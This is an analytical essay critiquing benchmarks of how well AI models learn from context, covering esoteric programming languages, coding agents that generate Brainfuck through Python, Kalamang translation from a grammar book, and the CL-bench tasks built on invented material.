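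It is unclear which models these scores describe. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Sharma and Chopra attributed exactly the same scores to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. In the May version, they attributed them to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. New runs would be very unlikely to reproduce every score. The prompt in the March version also contains the test cases, but the May version describes them as hidden from the model.

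### How rare are these languages?

The repository counts come from optional tags that people add to their GitHub projects. Sharma and Chopra accept that counting tags misses many projects, but argue that it does so evenly across languages, which would make the ratios reliable.

A second count casts doubt on this. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, counted files in an open collection of code. Brainfuck is about 340 times rarer than Python by repository tags, but about 100,000 times rarer by files. Shakespeare is about 62,000 times rarer than Python by tags and 10 million times rarer by files. One likely reason for the gap is that many repositories tagged "brainfuck" contain tools written in ordinary languages and hardly any Brainfuck. Brainfuck is the most common of the esoteric languages and Shakespeare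 the rarest in both counts, but the counts differ widely on how rare each language is.

A language can also be much rarer than Python without being new to a model. Two thousand repositories could contain a lot of Brainfuck code, and Sharma and colleagues say they don't claim the languages are new to the models.

Sharma and Chopra also argue that developers have little reason to train models on these languages, because nobody uses them for real work. This was more convincing before the benchmark came out, because a well-known benchmark gives developers a reason to train models on its languages. To keep ahead of such training, Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems in November 2026 and more every six months.

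### What did three demonstrations add?

In the few-shot version of the test, the prompt also contained three solved problems in the language. Across five models and five languages, 26 of 2,000 attempts succeeded without these examples and 31 of 2,000 succeeded with them, a gain of 0.25 percentage points.

Sharma and Chopra give the average gain as 0.8 points, but don't show how they calculated it. One calculation that gives 0.8 uses only the eight Brainfuck and Befunge-98 results in which a model solved something, and leaves out the other 17. The gain was not statistically significant.

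GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose from 2 problems to 7. This rise accounts for the whole net gain, since the other 24 score changes cancel out, but it is weak evidence that demonstrations helped. If demonstrations made no difference and five answers changed by chance, all five would change in the same direction about 6 percent of the time, and this was the largest of the 25 score changes.

Sharma and Chopra suggest that demonstrations may not make up for missing knowledge of a language. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Most of the problems may have been too hard for a model to solve completely, even with a useful demonstration. The prompts without demonstrations also included a manual with worked examples. The Brainfuck manual includes a program that prints "Hello World", which is the first of the 80 test problems. The comparison therefore measures only the effect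 of adding three demonstrations to a manual that already contains examples.

According to the paper's appendix, the three demonstrations for each language are solutions to three of the 80 test problems, although the main text describes them as not revealing any solutions. A model that copied them would score 3.75 percent, but only 5 of the 25 few-shot results are that high. In Shakespeare, no model solved more than one problem, even though the prompt supposedly contained the answers to three.

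Any of these models should be able to copy a short play, so either the appendix describes the demonstrations wrongly, or some of the demonstrations or the scoring didn't work. There is some evidence of faulty examples. One program that Sharma and Chopra present as tested contains the line "You are 72." Their language guide for a later study lists that line as invalid in Shakespeare, where numbers have to be built from nouns and adjectives.

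For contrast, Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study in which demonstrations raised accuracy in the language Pyth from 16.7 to 30.8 percent. They attribute the larger gain to Pyth's similarity to Python, which let models reuse what they knew. That may be right, but the models in that study also started well above zero, so an improvement was more likely to show.

### Unfamiliar or just hard?

Adding two numbers takes one short line of Python but much more work in Brainfuck. The program reads one character at a time as a numeric code, so "5" arrives as 53. It has to subtract 48 from each digit, combine the digits into numbers, handle minus signs, and convert the answer back into characters. A memory cell can't hold a number above 255, so the program has to spread larger numbers over several cells. Brainfuck has no named variables, so the programmer has to remember what each cell contains.

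All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can, but the solution may be long or hard to find. The perfect scores in Python rule out the problems' logic as the main difficulty, but the languages themselves could still be.

Sharma and Chopra take two different positions on this. When they introduce the benchmark, they list both rarity and exotic syntax as reasons for its difficulty, and call the syntax the more important one. In an appendix, they argue that rarity is probably the main cause, on four grounds:

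- AI systems have done olympiad mathematics at medal level.
- They have made new mathematical and scientific discoveries.
- Models do well in languages such as Rust, which are less common than Python.
- In another study, making a symbolic problem more complex lowered scores gradually, whereas scores on the esoteric languages fall straight to zero above the easiest level.

The first two points show that models can solve very hard problems in notation they know well, but not how hard it is to write Brainfuck, just as a great mathematician might still struggle to do long division in Roman numerals. Rust is a poor comparison because it is more common than Brainfuck and far more convenient. The fourth point compares different tasks. One would also expect a sharp drop if the harder problems needed much longer programs, since one wrong character can ruin a program and there is no partial credit.

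The scores don't closely follow how rare a language is. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many tagged repositories as Befunge-98, but the best score in Befunge-98 is almost twice as high. Convenience seems to matter at least as much as rarity in this comparison, because Befunge-98 has built-in commands for reading and printing whole numbers and Brainfuck doesn't.

Sharma and Chopra also take the models' errors as a sign that the models had learned the syntax of Brainfuck, the more common language. Between 12 and 20 percent of the Brainfuck programs failed before they could run, compared with 100 percent of the Whitespace programs. But Brainfuck has almost no syntax to get wrong. Any text with matching square brackets is a valid program, because the language ignores every character that isn't a command.

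The Whitespace language is supposed to ignore visible characters. Yet Sharma and Chopra attribute the models' failures to their interpreter (the program that runs the code), which they say rejects a program at the first visible character. If so, the interpreter was stricter than the language, and a model that put an English comment in its program would have failed for that reason alone.

They admit that a firm conclusion about rarity would need a controlled experiment, in which models get different amounts of training on an invented language of fixed complexity. An easier test would be to invent a language as convenient as Python, but with different words and syntax, and give models a full manual for it. If they still did badly, unfamiliarity would be a much better explanation.

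### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

The follow-up study gave models far more help. Sharma and colleagues tested six coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. The agents worked through the same 80 problems in order, in four of the five languages. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent could run its programs as often as it liked and submit up to three answers per problem. After each submission, it learned only how many of the six hidden tests it had passed. Its files stayed available from one problem to the next.

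| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

The figures are percentages of the 80 problems. They were stable, since two repeat runs of each test changed no result by more than two problems. (The Kimi row may describe an older model, because the identifier that the researchers list for it is "kimi-k2-thinking".)

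The strongest agents mostly used Python programs to generate their Brainfuck code, a technique the researchers call metaprogramming. Claude Opus 4.6 switched to it on the fourth problem, adding two numbers, after its handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters failed. It wrote Python tools that kept track of the memory cells and did the arithmetic digit by digit. These generated a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests. The agent reused the tools on later problems, and nothing in its instructions had suggested the idea.

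When the researchers banned this, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The benefit wasn't specific to Python. Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

Metaprogramming explains only part of the improvement over the original test. In that test, GPT-5.4 solved 2 Brainfuck problems in a single try and 5 after feedback, if those scores really were GPT-5.4's. As an agent without metaprogramming, it solved 29. Other differences from the original test include unlimited practice runs, files that carried over between problems, and a guide that warned about common mistakes, such as treating the character "5" as the number 5. The original scores were therefore a very poor measure of what the models could do with the languages.

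Results changed most in Whitespace, where no model had solved a single problem before and three agents now solved all 80. The strong agents first wrote a small translator that converted readable commands into the language's invisible characters. The earlier scores of zero were probably due more to the difficulty of typing the language than to the difficulty of understanding it.

Rarity also predicts the agents' scores poorly. The six agents, which could test their programs, averaged 84 percent in Whitespace, 48 percent in Shakespeare and Befunge-98, and 35 percent in Brainfuck. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages, but it also makes arithmetic the most laborious.

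### What were the weaker agents missing?

Sharma and colleagues next tried to pass the successful strategy on to three weaker agents. One version of the help was written advice on how to build a generator and store numbers as separate digits. The other added working Python code for these jobs, but no solutions to the problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
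|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The code greatly improved the results of two of the three agents, while the advice made almost no difference. All three already had a description of Brainfuck, so those two can't have been failing just because they didn't know what its commands did. They seem to have been unable to build reliable tools from those commands. That is more an engineering problem than a problem of unfamiliarity, although an agent with more experience of Brainfuck might have found the tools easier to build.

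### Does the workaround defeat the test?

Sharma and Chopra chose these languages so that models could not rely on their knowledge of ordinary programming. A model that writes Python to generate Brainfuck can still use most of that knowledge. It has to learn what Brainfuck's eight commands do, which the manual explains in a few lines, but it can do nearly everything else in Python, which it has been trained on heavily. Its training data may also have included programs that generate Brainfuck.

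The workaround is legitimate if the claim is that a model can get work done in an unfamiliar language. Sharma and colleagues compare the task to working with a company's private programming language, where an employer would be happy with any method that produced correct code. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that GPT-5.4 can work in an unfamiliar language when it has a manual and can test its work.

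The same scores are weak evidence that a model learned to think in a new language as fluently as in Python. Banning the workaround only partly solves this problem, because writing Brainfuck directly also tests whether a model can keep track of thousands of symbols without error. A model could understand the language completely and still fail, as a person would if they had to write such a program without notes.

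The score also no longer measures learning from a fixed prompt. Across 80 problems, an agent accumulates tools, test results and lessons from its mistakes. This is still in-context learning in a broad sense, but the agent creates much of the material it learns from, so two agents that start with the same manual can soon have very different information.

The study suggests that tests in familiar languages can hide large differences between models. The six agents' scores differed by at most 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in popular Python projects, but their averages in the esoteric languages differed by up to 88.4 points. One possible reason is that all six have had plenty of training on Python projects, which evens out their scores much as deliberate fine-tuning does. But the esoteric problems may also separate agents more sharply, since those that can build working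 tools solve most of the problems and the rest solve hardly any.

### Translating from a grammar book

Human languages can also be unfamiliar to a model. The benchmark Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB) tests translation between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. As *Cartridges* (2025) describes, the model receives a grammar book, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The whole book is long, so researchers often use an extract. One extract, of about 50,000 tokens, contains an overview of the language, a table of word parts and the full word list.

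The argument that models have little prior knowledge of Kalamang is that little Kalamang text exists online. This argument is stronger than the one for Brainfuck, which has thousands of public projects. But according to *SIEVE* (2026), the online Kalamang text is essentially a single grammar book, which is also the source of the material in the prompt. A model trained on the book could already know some of what the prompt is supposed to teach. An evaluator can check this by asking for translations without including the material in the prompt.

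A good translation wouldn't show which part of the material the model had used. The model could look up each word in the list and copy the word order of a similar sentence, without using the book's explanations. To measure what each part contributes, an evaluator would have to test the explanations, the word list and the sentence pairs separately and in combination.

The difference matters for few-shot tests because the sentence pairs are demonstrations and the explanations are instructions. A model that improved only with the sentence pairs would be learning from examples, or at least copying from them. A model that improved with the explanations alone would be applying rules that someone else had worked out. Grammar books usually contain translated examples, so a test with "only the book" would still mix the two unless the evaluator removed those examples.

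### Fictional laws and invented manuals

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test, CL-bench, in which each prompt contains new material that the model has to learn and use. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material, called contexts. One context is the manual for an invented drone delivery system, and the model has to turn an operator's requests into the system's commands. Others describe the laws and past court cases of a fictional country, which the model has to apply to new disputes.

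The researchers had experts create the material in three ways, which differ in how well they guarantee that it is new:

| Method | Example | How a model could already know it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing it | A fictional country's legal system | It may know similar real systems |
| Altering real material | A changed scientific definition | It probably knows the original |
| Choosing obscure or recent material | A newly released product manual | Its training data may include the material itself |

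Invented material gives the best guarantee that a task is new to the model, until a developer trains on the published benchmark. Altered material is also new, but it often contradicts what the model knows, so a failure is as hard to interpret as a failure to follow swapped labels. Recent material becomes less useful with each generation of models, because later training data is more likely to include it.

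To check that the tasks depended on the contexts, the researchers also gave a model the tasks without them, and it solved fewer than 1 percent. As with the linguistics puzzles, prior knowledge may still matter when the model has the context. A model trained on thousands of similar manuals would probably follow the drone manual more easily, so a difference between two models' scores on CL-bench could partly reflect their background knowledge.

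In February 2026, the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. They conclude that models are still poor at learning from context, and report that many failures came from ignoring the context. They also found failures in following instructions and in reasoning over long texts, which can happen even when all the material is familiar.

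Strict marking may also make the models look worse at learning than they were. Each task has an average of 16.6 separate requirements for a good answer. A model that met each requirement 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them on only about 17 percent of tasks. A model could therefore have learned most of the material and still give few perfect answers.

The tasks closest to a few-shot test require the model to work out a law from experimental data instead of reading it in a manual. Dou and colleagues group these with tasks about simulated environments, and the models solved only 11.8 percent of that category on average. Inferring a rule is probably harder than applying a stated one. But the prompts in this category were also the longest, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 8,300 to 12,200 in the others, so length may account for some of the difference.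 A fairer comparison would test the same rule twice, once stated and once only implied by data, in prompts of equal length.

Newer models have since overtaken all the models behind these scores. Given how quickly ARC-AGI-3 scores rose during 2026, CL-bench's early scores are better evidence of how hard the benchmark was at its release than of what current models can learn from a prompt.
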